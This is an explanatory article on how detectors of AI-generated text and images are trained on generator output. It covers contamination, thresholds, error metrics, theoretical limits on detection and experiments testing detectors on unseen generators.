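# Training detectors of AI-generated content on AI-generated data

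## How detectors come to learn from the systems they are meant to catch

A detector of AI-generated content is a program that estimates whether a text, image or recording came from a generative model or from a person or camera. Universities run detectors on essays, journals on manuscripts, and websites on reviews and photographs. Most detectors are classifiers, neural networks that learn from labeled examples to tell the two kinds of material apart. The examples include a real class, which people or cameras made, and a synthetic class, which generators (models that produce text, images, audio or video) made.

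The real class has many natural sources, from newspaper archives to photo collections, but the synthetic class has almost none. Model-written text is all over the web, but it carries no label, and sorting it from human text would take the working detector that the builder lacks. Builders can instead prompt a generator themselves, so they know where the output came from, and ten thousand labelled essays cost little more than the computing time. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial text detector built this way. Its makers combine public datasets with texts they generate from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and open-source models, and their training database holds 16 million news documents and 234,000 essays.

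Some detectors skip this training. Binoculars scores a text by how predictable it is to two existing language models, though *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) still uses labelled examples of human and machine text to set the cut-off between them. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) went further in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, and asked general-purpose models who had written a text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written documents in their collection, level with the trained detector Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Two years earlier, GPT-4o had answered the same question with 55% accuracy on prose, barely better than chance. Prompting removes the need for labelled training examples, but Desai and colleagues still needed labelled benchmarks to measure those rates.

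### The procedure, from archive to test

A university that wants to check coursework for AI-generated text might take 10,000 old student essays from its archive, have one language model write another 10,000, and train a detector on both sets. Commercial developers follow much the same steps, which *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes in unusual detail.

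Builders first collect the real items, and they risk contamination, which means that some items labelled real are synthetic. If the university used last year's essays, an unknown share would be chatbot work, and training would teach the detector to classify such work as human. Builders therefore select items by date. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Emi and Spero drew their pool of about 28 million human documents only from datasets of 2021 and earlier. Most of the human sources in *DetectAnyLLM* (2025) predate 2021. *SlopShape* (2026), a study of commercial blog posts, took the human half of its data, 2,250 posts, from archived web captures from before ChatGPT. Selecting by date has a drawback, because old essays answer old assignments and the detector will have to judge new ones. An early date also doesn't guarantee that all the text is human. Desai and colleagues had to exclude some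 supposedly pre-2022 web text because someone had appended AI-written summaries to it.

Next the university generates the synthetic class. If it simply asked a model for 10,000 essays, the detector might learn which topics the model tends to choose or how long its essays run. Emi and Spero avoid this with "mirror prompts". They show the model a human essay and ask for a fitting title, then ask for an essay with that title and about the same number of words. Each human essay is then paired with a synthetic one that ideally differs from it only in the traces of generation. *LLMTrace* (2025) likewise pairs every AI text with a human one on the same theme. It also controls for length by drawing human texts evenly from several length bands and including the target length in the prompts.

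Dataset builders then have to clean the output. Language models often open with a line such as "Sure, here is an essay", which a student would delete before handing the essay in, and a classifier trained on such lines learns little else. Human texts can contain giveaways too. Adam and colleagues show an example from a public dataset of scientific papers in which the human text is all in lower case, with stray spaces around the punctuation, while its AI counterpart is typed normally. Such a cue is called a shortcut because it separates the classes in the dataset but has nothing to do with generation.

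The choice of generator matters just as much, and the university was careless to use a single model to write all the AI-generated essays in its training data. Every generator leaves a statistical trace, called a fingerprint, in its output. A detector can learn one model's fingerprint so closely that it misses essays from any other model, a problem called fingerprint overfitting. Finding out how often this happens in practice requires testing detectors on generators they were not trained on.

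During training, the network gives each essay a score between 0 and 1, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that synthetic essays score higher and real ones lower. Say the university trains on 8,000 essays of each class and holds back 2,000 of each. Emi and Spero found that accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 examples per type of text, which they attributed to most examples being too easy for the network to learn anything from. So they ran the half-trained detector over their pool of human documents, picked out the ones it wrongly flagged, had language models write mirrors of those, added both to the training set and trained again. Repeating this cut the share of held-out human documents wrongly flagged from 2.29% to 0.02%.

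The university must also pick a threshold, the score above which an essay counts as synthetic. The obvious choice of 0.5 can work very badly. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports that GLTR, an older detector based on word probabilities, flagged 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.05% at 0.95. According to *RAID* (2024), a large benchmark of text detectors, neural detectors at common thresholds often flag more than 10% of human writing, and it is safer to set the threshold using the kind of human text the detector will be used on. Adam and colleagues compare detectors at the threshold that flags 1% of human texts, because a false accusation seriously harms a writer. The university does the same, using 1,000 of its spare student essays to find the score that only ten of them exceed. A threshold that works for one generator may not work for the next, as Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026)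 point out for images in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*.

Finally, the university tests the detector on the other 1,000 spare student essays and an equal number of the spare model-written ones. Evaluation leakage can occur here, through any link between training and test data that raises the score without making the detector better on new material. If the university splits its essays at random, a student's essay may land in the training set while its mirror, with the same title and much the same argument, lands in the test set. Willi and colleagues keep each photograph and all its synthetic variants on the same side of the split. *SlopShape* goes further and splits by company, so no firm's blog appears on both sides.

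Even a careful split leaves the training and test essays linked, because the same model wrote both from the same prompts and the same script cleaned them. A high score therefore shows only that the detector recognises this model's essays under these conditions, and the university wants to know more than that. Adam and colleagues, who sell a detector, call scores on data that resembles the training data overly optimistic. They find that detectors with similar scores on such data can differ widely on unfamiliar material.

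### What the scores measure

Suppose the university's test comes out like this.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 model-written essays | 940 | 60 |
| 1,000 student essays | 10 | 990 |

The true-positive rate is the share of synthetic items that the detector flags, here 94%. Some authors instead report the false-negative rate, the share of synthetic items it misses, here 6%. The false-positive rate is the share of real items that it wrongly flags, here 1%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detector's accuracy on synthetic items and its accuracy on real ones, here (94% + 99%) / 2 = 96.5%. A detector that guesses gets 50%.

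The averaging matters because real caseloads are unbalanced. If 500 of the next 10,000 essays are model-written, a detector that never flags anything is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the university's detector would catch about 470 of the 500 but also flag about 95 honest students, so roughly one accusation in six would be false.

Both error rates depend on the text being tested as well as on the detector. The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors as available in June 2026. When a model wrote from a basic prompt, the detectors each missed at most two of 297 passages. When the model had five samples of a particular author's work to imitate, they each missed between 30 and 53 of 297. Of 495 human-written passages, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%. Zero out of 495 is a good result,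 but it is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%, and the passages came from only 99 authors.

A fourth measure, the AUROC, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random synthetic item above a random real one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ordering. Suppose three model-written essays score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three student essays score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model-written essay scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. However, the AUROC does not show how many synthetic items a detector catches at a particular threshold. A university that refuses to flag any of these students can flag only scores above 0.6, so it will catch only two of the three model-written essays.

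*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports that its detector wrongly flags 0.0041% of human texts and misses 0.3396% of AI-written ones, with an AUROC of 0.9916. These three figures must come from different test sets or different ways of scoring. If one score and one threshold had produced both error rates, a random AI-written text would score above the threshold and a random human text below it at least 99.6% of the time, so the AUROC would be at least 0.996.

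### The adversarial network

The loop between detector and generator is older than chatbots. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two neural networks against each other. The generator turned random noise into, say, an image of a face. The discriminator, in effect a detector, estimated the probability that an image came from the training data rather than the generator. Training alternated between improving the discriminator's ability to tell a fresh batch of real and generated images apart and improving the generator's ability to fool it. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. They proved that, with unlimited capacity and an optimal discriminator in every round, the generator ends up matching the distribution of the real data exactly and the discriminator outputs 1/2 for everything,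 though this guarantee does not extend to actual networks.

In the university's version of this loop, the detector learns from the generator, but the generator never learns from the detector. Commercial builders have added some feedback from the detector. At GPTZero, Adam and colleagues use their detector's gradients to find the words that most raise a text's AI score, replace them, and train on the altered texts.

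### Fingerprints and shortcuts

In images, the fingerprint has a fairly clear physical cause. Many generators work on a small grid and enlarge it in stages. *S^2F-Net* (2026) explains that doubling the height and width turns each value into four, and the model has to invent the fine detail that the coarse grid lacks. Because the same operation repeats at every position, it produces sharp peaks in the image's Fourier transform, which breaks the image down into waves of different frequencies. Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, describe peaks at periods of 4, 8 or 16 pixels, in a pattern that differs between generators.

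To test how well these peaks reveal generated images, Mandelli and colleagues built a simple detector that only averages the energy at the positions where the peaks are expected. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, the version for period 8 caught every Midjourney image but only 30% of those from Starry AI. They then erased the peaks and reran five deep-learning detectors. One lost about half its detections, another lost up to a quarter, and the other three lost less than a tenth. So trained detectors mostly don't use the trace that researchers can see and explain, and what they do use remains largely unknown. The peaks also may not last. *Image Generation Models* (2026) reports that Durall and colleagues, who had used such distortions to catch generated images, also proposed a training penalty that pushes a generator's spectrum towards that of real photographs.

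The fingerprint in text lies mainly in word choice. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words of each text hardly lowered accuracy, so the classifier cannot have relied mainly on grammar or argument. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the texts, so some of the fingerprint lies in what each model writes about. Performance levelled off at about 10,000 training texts per model, which is also the size of the university's synthetic dataset. The study tested whether a classifier could separate models from each other, not from people, but it shows how much a detector can learn about a particular model.

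A fingerprint is real evidence of generation, if only by one generator, whereas a shortcut reflects only how someone assembled the dataset. The two can look alike. JPEG compression's grid of 8 by 8 pixels shows up in the frequency spectrum, where some generators also leave peaks, so Mandelli and colleagues used only uncompressed images. If every photograph in a training set is a JPEG and no generated image is, a detector can score almost perfectly by recognising compression, but it will then mistake any generated image saved as a JPEG for a photograph. The university would have the same problem if its archive had stored old essays with a line break at the end of every line.

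In text, a generator's fingerprint is harder to separate from incidental formatting. Desai and colleagues report that the strongest models associate curly quotation marks with GPT and spaced dashes with Claude. These habits come from the generator, so they are part of its fingerprint. But Emi and Spero standardise quotation marks in their benchmark so that no detector can rely on formatting. This is also sensible, since a word processor can change every quotation mark in an essay without changing the wording.

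Evidence on how much harm these faults do comes from probability theory, controlled experiments that vary the training data, records of synthetic material in data labelled as human, audits of benchmarks, and tests on material in circulation. Separate experiments concern language models that judge or monitor the output of their own model family, where some of the same problems may arise.

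## What probability theory says about learning from imperfect examples

Probability theory describes the best detector that could be trained on a given kind of data, with unlimited examples and a network flexible enough to fit them. No actual detector can do better on the same kind of data. Fairly simple arithmetic shows how this ideal detector behaves when some training examples are mislabeled or come from the wrong generator.

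### The ideal detector

Suppose a training set has equally many items in each class. Let p_synthetic(x) be the probability that the generators behind the synthetic class produce a particular item x, and p_real(x) the probability that the people or cameras behind the real class do. In an endless training set, the share of copies of x that carry the synthetic label is

p_synthetic(x) / (p_synthetic(x) + p_real(x))

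and the ideal detector gives x exactly that score. Under the usual training rule, a network pays a penalty of −log(score) whenever x turns up labelled synthetic and −log(1 − score) whenever it turns up labelled real. The average penalty is smallest when the score equals the share. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the same formula for the discriminator in their adversarial network, with the two classes swapped.

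Whole essays rarely recur, so a single feature makes a better example. Suppose 1% of student essays, 0.1% of model A's essays and 5% of model B's essays open with a rhetorical question. If model A wrote the entire synthetic class, a detector that uses only the opening should give such an essay a score of 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or 0.09, which points strongly to a student. If A and B each wrote half, the rate in the synthetic class is 2.55% and the score becomes 2.55 / 3.55, or 0.72. Both scores are correct for their training sets, even though the essay is the same.

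So a detector of AI-generated text can be ideal only for a particular mix of generators. Fingerprint overfitting can therefore happen even with perfect training, because a network that learns everything there is to learn from A's essays will classify B's writing patterns as human. If neither class contains anything like x, the formula becomes 0/0 and the score depends on how the network extrapolates.

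The ideal score increases with the ratio p_synthetic(x) / p_real(x), called the likelihood ratio. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that flagging every item whose ratio exceeds some cut-off catches as many synthetic items as possible for a given false-positive rate. The proportions of synthetic and real items affect the scores but not the ranking of items.

### How different machine and human text must be

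Even an ideal detector can't tell machine text from human text if machines and people write the same things equally often. The usual measure of how much the two distributions differ is the total variation distance (TV). It is the largest gap, over all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a machine's text falls in the set and the probability that a human's does. TV runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

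The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, added up this limit over all false-positive rates and obtained

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

A distance of 0.5 allows an AUROC of at most 0.875, and a distance of 0.2 allows at most 0.68. Catching 90% of machine text while flagging 1% of human text requires a distance of at least 0.89.

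The theorem holds for any two distributions. To conclude that detection will get harder, Sadasivan and colleagues also assume that more advanced models come closer to human text. They tested this on artificial three-token sequences, where they could calculate the distance exactly, and larger networks came closer. For real text, they compared four sizes of GPT-2 with the web text that it imitates. There are too many possible texts to count, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The estimated distance fell as the models grew. Merging words into groups can hide differences but never add any, so these estimates are lower bounds on the true distance. A falling lower bound does not prove that the true distance fell. Also, GPT-2 only continues text, whereas chatbots go through further training that gives them a style of their own.

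The inequality also gives a lower bound on the distance, which must be at least as large as any detector's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. The error rates that Desai and colleagues measured for Gemini 4 Carbon imply a distance of at least about 0.97 in their collection. Machine and human text were thus still far apart in 2026, at least when nobody was trying to disguise the machine text.

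Results on disguised text are harder to interpret. When Sadasivan and colleagues ran machine text through a paraphrasing model, one of OpenAI's detectors went from catching 100% of it to catching 60%, at a 1% false-positive rate. Paraphrasing may have made the text more like human writing. However, OpenAI had trained the detector on GPT-2's output, and a paraphraser is another generator with its own patterns, so a detector trained on paraphrased text might have caught more of it.

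Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a small distance matters much less when the detector has more text to judge. Suppose 55% of a machine's sentences and 45% of a person's contain some mark, so that TV is 0.1 for a single sentence. One sentence then gives an AUROC of 0.55. Over 100 independent sentences, the machine averages 55 marks and the person 45, each count typically varying by about five, and counting marks gives an AUROC of about 0.92. With 400 sentences it is above 0.99. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the distance between two collections of n independent texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, unless the two sources are identical. The number of texts needed for a given AUROC grows roughly with 1/TV², so a detector needs about four times as much text when the distance is halved.

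The two results are compatible, because the distance in the first theorem can refer to whole collections as well as single sentences. They rest on different assumptions about what is realistic. Chakraborty and colleagues are considering a social-media account with many posts, all by a bot or all by a person. A university often has one essay, whose sentences share a topic and an argument, so each adds less evidence than an independent sentence would. A second theorem in their paper allows for this dependence and shows that detection requires more text as the dependence gets stronger. The theory also doesn't help if a student wrote half the sentences and a model wrote the rest.

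Their experiments are better evidence that more text improves detection than of how much it does. Existing detectors improved from an AUROC of around 0.5 to around 0.9 as passages got longer. A simple classifier went from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two from the same source. That jump is suspiciously big, because two independent texts should give only about 0.81 if the classifier's scores follow bell curves and the second text carries as much evidence as the first.

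Both theorems describe a detector built from the exact machine and human distributions. A trained detector has to estimate those distributions from examples, and mistakes in the examples add to any error that the distance between the distributions makes unavoidable.

### Edits to the text under test

Students often rewrite part of what a model gives them. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, worked out how much editing makes detection impossible. By "contamination" they mean edits to the text the detector is judging, not mislabelled training data, so their theorem would apply even to a detector trained on perfect examples.

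In the model, a machine picks each token (a word or piece of a word) with probabilities that depend on a fixed number of preceding tokens. At each position, an editor overrides the machine with probability ε and may put in anything. Human writers differ, so the theory covers a class of them. A writer's separation from the machine is the logarithm of the largest ratio, across all tokens and contexts, of the machine's probability for a token to the writer's. D0 is the smallest separation of any writer in the class.

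Li and colleagues proved that once ε reaches 1 − exp(−D0), an editor can make every test's worst-case false-positive and false-negative rates add up to at least 100%, which makes the test useless no matter how long the text is. Below that boundary, some tests have error rates that both shrink to zero as the text gets longer.

Take D0 = 0.3. Since exp(0.3) is about 1.35, the machine is never more than 35% likelier to write a token than the closest human writer is, and the boundary is 1 − exp(−0.3), or about 26%. Suppose that in some context the machine writes "crucial" 27% of the time and "important" 73%, while this writer's figures are 20% and 80%. An editor who replaces a random 26% of the machine's choices with "important" lowers "crucial" to 74% of 27%, or 20%, which matches the writer. If an editor can do the same in every context, no detector can tell the edited text from the writer's.

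This is a worst case because it assumes the editor knows both sets of probabilities, which a student who rewrites every fourth sentence does not. D0 also depends on the machine's most unusual habit. If a model is a hundred times as likely as any human writer to use even one token, D0 is at least 4.6 and the boundary is about 99%. A figure like 26% therefore applies only to models without strong verbal habits. Sun and colleagues were able to tell chat models apart by their words, which suggests that current models have many such habits.

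A university can't run the optimal test because it lacks the necessary information about the human writers and the amount of editing. But the proof led to a practical change called clipping, which limits how much any single token can count as evidence for a human author. Li and colleagues replaced 20% of the text in machine-written passages with human text and set detectors to a 5% false-positive rate. Clipping raised the average detection rate of all seven detectors they tried. The rate for Binoculars rose by 27 percentage points when the replacements were scattered at random.

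### Synthetic items in the real class

Suppose now that a share c of the real class is synthetic. The simplest case is random contamination, where every synthetic essay had the same chance of slipping in, so the mislabelled essays look like the synthetic class as a whole. The detector then learns from a real class that follows (1 − c) × p_real + c × p_synthetic. Writing r for the likelihood ratio, its ideal score changes from r / (r + 1) to

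r / ((1 + c) × r + 1 − c).

This still rises with r, so the ranking of items is the same as with clean data. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, extended this result to errors in both classes, provided that the two shares of wrong labels add up to less than 1.

The scores themselves do change. With c = 3%, an essay that should score 0.99 scores 0.96, and no essay can score above 0.971. A threshold of 0.98 carried over from a detector trained on clean data would therefore flag nothing. A threshold of 0.5 is unaffected, because a ratio of 1 gives a score of 0.5 for any c.

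The damage to test scores depends on the measure. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) showed that if a share c of the test items labeled real is synthetic, the measured AUROC is (1 − c) × AUROC + c/2. With 3% contamination, a true AUROC of 0.99 is measured as 0.975, and a perfect detector gets 0.985. Balanced accuracy shrinks by the same rule, so the university's 96.5% would be measured as 95.1%. The same rule applies to every detector, so the better detector still scores higher.

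The false-positive rate suffers much more. A detector will rightly flag most of the synthetic essays in the real class, and the test will count each of these as a false accusation:

measured false-positive rate = (1 − c) × FPR + c × TPR.

Suppose c = 3%, the detector's true false-positive rate (FPR) is 0.5% and its true-positive rate (TPR) is 95%. Out of 1,000 supposed student essays, 970 are genuine, and the detector flags about five of them. A chatbot wrote the other 30, and the detector flags 28 or 29 of those. Counting all these flags as false positives gives a measured FPR of 3.3%, more than six times the true rate.

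A university that doesn't know this will raise its threshold. If it insists on a measured rate of 1%, only ten of the 1,000 essays may score above the threshold. Even if all ten are chatbot essays, they are only a third of the 30, so the true-positive rate cannot exceed 33%. The cap is the target rate divided by c, so at a target of 0.1% the detector could catch no more than 3.3% of machine-written essays, however good it was.

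Very low published false-positive rates therefore imply very clean test data, if any contamination is random. At the 0.0041% that Glickenhaus and colleagues report, at most about one in 24,000 of the supposedly human test items could be synthetic. The share could be higher only if the additional synthetic text were of a kind that the detector misses.

Anyone who knows c can solve the equation for the true rate, but the answer is very sensitive to errors in c. In the example above, a university would calculate a false-positive rate of about 1% if it believed c was 2.5%, and 0.01% if it believed c was 3.5%.

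Blanchard and colleagues also found that c can be estimated from the contaminated data alone, provided that models write some kind of text that people practically never do. Suppose a phrase appears in 10% of the synthetic essays and 0.3% of the archive. If no student ever writes it, every archived essay with that phrase came from a model, and c is 0.3 / 10, or 3%. If some students do write it, 3% is only an upper limit.

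All this assumes ample data and a flexible network. Random errors can do far more harm to simpler methods. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) cites a result by Long and Servedio that flipping labels at random can make some standard linear classifiers perform about as well as guessing.

### When an earlier detector cleaned the archive

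A university that suspects its archive contains synthetic essays might run an existing detector over it and remove the essays it flags. This reduces the contamination, but what remains is no longer random, because it consists of the synthetic essays that the detector missed.

Suppose the archive holds 9,000 student essays and 1,000 chatbot essays. The old detector removes 80% of the chatbot essays, leaving 200, about 2% of the new real class (ignoring the few student essays that it wrongly removes). The university then generates 9,200 new essays with the same chatbots as the synthetic class, and 20% of these, or 1,840, are of the kind that the old detector misses. For this kind of essay, the training set contains 1,840 examples labelled synthetic and 200 labelled real, so even an essay that no student would write can score at most 1,840 / 2,040, or 0.90. For the kinds that the old detector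 catches, no wrong labels remain, so the score can reach 1.

The new detector also ranks essays in the wrong order. It gives a score of 0.89 to a missed-kind essay that a chatbot is 100 times more likely to write than a student is, but 0.91 to a caught-kind essay that a chatbot is only ten times more likely to write. At any threshold above 0.90, it flags none of the essays that the old detector missed. If the same number of mislabelled essays had been a random sample, both kinds could have scored up to 0.98 and the order would have been correct.

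The effect is stronger if the 200 remaining essays came from a chatbot that the university did not use for its synthetic class. If the archive were clean, the training set would contain nothing like them, and the new detector might still catch them if they resembled other models' essays. With the 200 in the archive, every example of this kind is labeled "real", so the ideal score for one that no student would write is zero, and training teaches the detector to pass such essays.

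Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan analysed labelling errors that depend on the item. When only synthetic items are mislabelled, an item's probability of being labelled synthetic is its true probability of being synthetic multiplied by the chance that, if synthetic, it is labelled correctly. They show that if this chance varies between items, the two probabilities may rank items differently. The ranking stays the same if items become less likely to be mislabelled as their true probability of being synthetic rises. A filter would meet this condition if it failed only on truly ambiguous essays, but not if it failed on the unmistakable style of a new model.

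Wrong labels can do little harm when they are mostly on ambiguous items. In one experiment on images of handwritten zeros and nines, about 12% of the training labels were wrong, mostly for digits near the boundary between the two classes. A simple linear classifier got 98.5% of clean test images right, compared with 99.4% when almost no labels were wrong.

Selective contamination is also hard to notice. Random contamination raises the measured false-positive rate, which might prompt someone to look at the flagged essays. But if the same old detector cleaned the test data, the new detector also passes the synthetic essays left there, so the measured rate stays low. The cleaning also removes difficult human essays. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the old detector would discard 90 of the 9,000 student essays, the ones that look most machine-written. The new detector would then not be trained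 or tested on such essays. Emi and Spero, by contrast, retrain on human documents that were wrongly flagged.

The standard corrections offer little help. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) estimates the best achievable balanced error and AUROC from imperfect labels, but it excludes errors that depend on the item in arbitrary ways, because recovering the true probabilities would then take additional assumptions.

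### Generators that the training set lacks

Even with perfect labels, a detector will meet essays from models that did not exist when it was trained. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a classifier can do on new data than on the kind it learned from. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

error on new data ≤ error on familiar data + divergence + λ.

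Any two detectors of the type being trained disagree on some share of familiar items and some share of new items. The divergence is the largest gap between these two shares over all pairs of detectors. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single detector of that type achieves on both kinds of data.

The proof compares the trained detector with the detector that does best on familiar and new data combined. If both detectors are accurate on familiar data, they must mostly agree there. The divergence between familiar and new data then limits how much more often they can disagree on new data. Any error that the trained detector makes and the other doesn't is one of these disagreements.

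Suppose one detector relies on words that model A uses often and another relies on A's very even sentence lengths. On a test set of half student essays and half essays by A, both detectors are nearly perfect, and they disagree on 1% of the essays. Model B also writes even sentences but does not share A's vocabulary, so when B's essays replace A's, the two detectors disagree on 41%. The divergence is then at least 40 percentage points. If the trained detector's error on A's test set is 1% and λ is 2%, the bound allows an error of 43% on B's, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on A's essays does not favour sentence length over vocabulary, so the trained detector's low error on A's test set does not show which of the two it learned.

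However, the bound gives only the maximum error, and the actual error can be lower. A detector that relied on sentence length, for example, might have an error of 2% on B's essays. The bound is probably high for most pairs of chatbots, because Ben-David and colleagues estimate divergence by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of data apart, and Sun and colleagues' classifier did this easily for chat models. But models can differ from one another in many ways and still share traits that distinguish them all from people. The bound does not account for this because it considers the worst pair of detectors.

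Estimating the divergence requires only unlabelled samples, but estimating λ requires labelled examples from the new generator. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls λ the non-estimable term and notes that a classifier may fail to transfer even when the divergence is zero. If model B wrote just as the students in the archive do, no detector could do well on both the old and new generators, and λ would be large.

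Once a new model is available, the university can prompt it for essays. Ben-David and colleagues also studied training on a weighted mix of old and new data. As the weight on the new data increases, the divergence and λ matter less, but the detector depends more on what may be a small sample. Before the model is released, the university has no samples from it and so cannot estimate the divergence or λ.

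The most important inputs to these formulas have to be measured. Only inspecting actual archives can show what c is, and whether the mislabelled items are a random sample or the ones an earlier filter missed. In theory, a detector's accuracy on a new generator could be anywhere from almost undiminished to barely better than guessing. It depends on how many traces the generators share, which only experiments can show.

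## Experiments that train on some generators and test on others

Training a detector on some generators and testing it on others is a direct way to measure fingerprint overfitting. In an influential early experiment, described in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 images from ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). They tested it on ten other generators, including more GANs, face-swapping software and a network that enlarges photographs.

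The measure was average precision. For each synthetic item, it takes the share of synthetic items among everything the detector ranked at least as high, then averages these shares. Like the AUROC, it needs no threshold. When half the items are synthetic, a detector that guesses at random gets about 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The ProGAN detector averaged 0.91 over all 11 generators, including ProGAN.

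This result depended on how Wang and colleagues prepared the training images. With unaltered images, average precision was 0.72 on the GAN BigGAN and 0.67 on another, GauGAN. When they blurred and compressed images at random during training, the figures rose to 0.88 and 0.98, although the test images were not blurred or compressed. Blurring removes fine detail, so the network probably had to learn coarser traces that more generators share. The same treatment lowered average precision on enlarged photographs (from 0.94 to 0.64) and face swaps (from 0.98 to 0.66), whose traces presumably lie in the fine detail. More varied training content also helped, with detectors averaging 0.81 when trained on ProGAN images of two kinds of object and 0.91 when trained on 16 kinds.

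Wang and colleagues suggested that the image generators of the day shared systematic flaws, which was plausible because all 11 built images by repeated convolution and enlargement. Diffusion models work differently, starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) retested the ProGAN detector on Synthbuster, a benchmark of images from newer generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. It was right 51% of the time, barely better than guessing.

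In 2026, Willi and colleagues found the same failure in both directions. They used Wang and colleagues' recipe to train a network on each of three datasets, then measured each network's average precision on all three. One dataset, CNNSpot, comes from Wang and colleagues and has ProGAN images for training and images mostly from GANs for testing. The other two consist of diffusion images made to match real photographs.

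| Training data | Tested on SynthCLIC (diffusion) | Tested on SynthBuster+ (diffusion) | Tested on CNNSpot (mostly GANs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthCLIC | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| SynthBuster+ | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| CNNSpot | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

Detectors did no better than chance when transferred between GANs and diffusion models. The two diffusion datasets share several generators, so the drop from 0.98 to 0.80 must be partly due to their different photographs and prompts.

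Transfer can be worse than chance. Willi and colleagues also built a detector on CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, and trained it on SynthCLIC. On CNNSpot its AUROC was 0.094, which means it rated a photograph as more likely to be generated than an actual generated image about 91% of the time. Its scores tended to be high for clean, polished images and low for messy ones. That pattern suits recent diffusion models, whose images look more polished than ordinary photographs, but many of the GAN images in CNNSpot are small and visibly flawed. Using polish as a cue would explain the reversal, but the correlations don't prove that the detector did so.

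### Thousands of generators

Park and Owens suspected that training sets contained too few generators. They downloaded 4,763 image models from Hugging Face, a site where people share models, starting with the most popular, and sampled about 400 images from each. All appear to be latent diffusion models, which remove noise from a compressed version of the image and then decode the result. A large fraction are adaptations of Stable Diffusion. Park and Owens added 19 hand-picked generators of several types, with about 41,000 images each, and kept 21 others for testing. The full dataset has 2.7 million synthetic images from 4,803 generators, paired with an equal number of real images.

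They compared the resulting detector with detectors trained on earlier datasets. The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over generators.

| Training data | Generators | CNNSpot | Synthbuster | GenImage | Park and Owens' test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN only | 1 | 71.4 | 50.8 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| RED140 | 140 | 69.4 | 55.8 | 67.4 | 56.2 |
| GenImage | 8 | 79.5 | 71.9 | 99.0 | 81.8 |
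| Community Forensics | 4,782 | 90.1 | 90.8 | 95.7 | 89.2 |

The 99.0% in the GenImage row comes from training and testing on images from GenImage, a benchmark with eight generators. The Community Forensics training set also includes some generators from the older benchmarks, such as ProGAN and BigGAN. The last column is the fairest test of the Community Forensics detector because it contains only generators that Park and Owens held out. An accuracy of 89.2% still means about one error in nine images, and Park and Owens advise against using their detectors directly in the real world.

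The rows of this table differ in much more than the number of generators, so Park and Owens also ran a controlled experiment. They fixed the training set at 100,000 images and varied the number of generators from 3 to 3,333, with ten random draws for each number. All the training generators were latent diffusion models. Performance rose steadily with the number of generators and began to flatten beyond 1,000. The largest gains were on GANs and on diffusion models that work directly on pixels, even though the training data contained neither.

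The lower end of this curve is harder to interpret. Three generators with 400 images each supply only 1,200 images, so the smallest training sets must have included either extra samples or many repeats. If they included repeats, part of the gain came from having more distinct images.

Park and Owens compared training on images from 1,000 random generators with training on the same number of images from ten popular ones. Training on the 1,000 generators gave better results at every training set size. Beyond about 27,000 images, adding more from the same generators improved performance little.

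### Number against variety

The detector trained on GenImage's eight generators beat the one trained on RED140's 140 in every column of the table. RED140 has only a tenth as many images, but its 140,000 are well past the point where Park and Owens saw diminishing returns, and the detector trained on it had the advantage of their own training procedure. The kind of generator probably matters more here. RED140 grew out of a collection of 116 generators of older types such as GANs, whereas most of GenImage's generators are diffusion models, like most of those in the newer test sets.

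Park and Owens tested the effect of variety more directly, evaluating their detectors on images from commercial generators such as DALL·E 3 and Midjourney. Training on the 19 hand-picked generators worked about as well as training on all 4,763 downloaded ones, with fewer than half as many images, so a few generators of different types can be as useful as thousands of one type. Training on both sets worked better than training on either alone.

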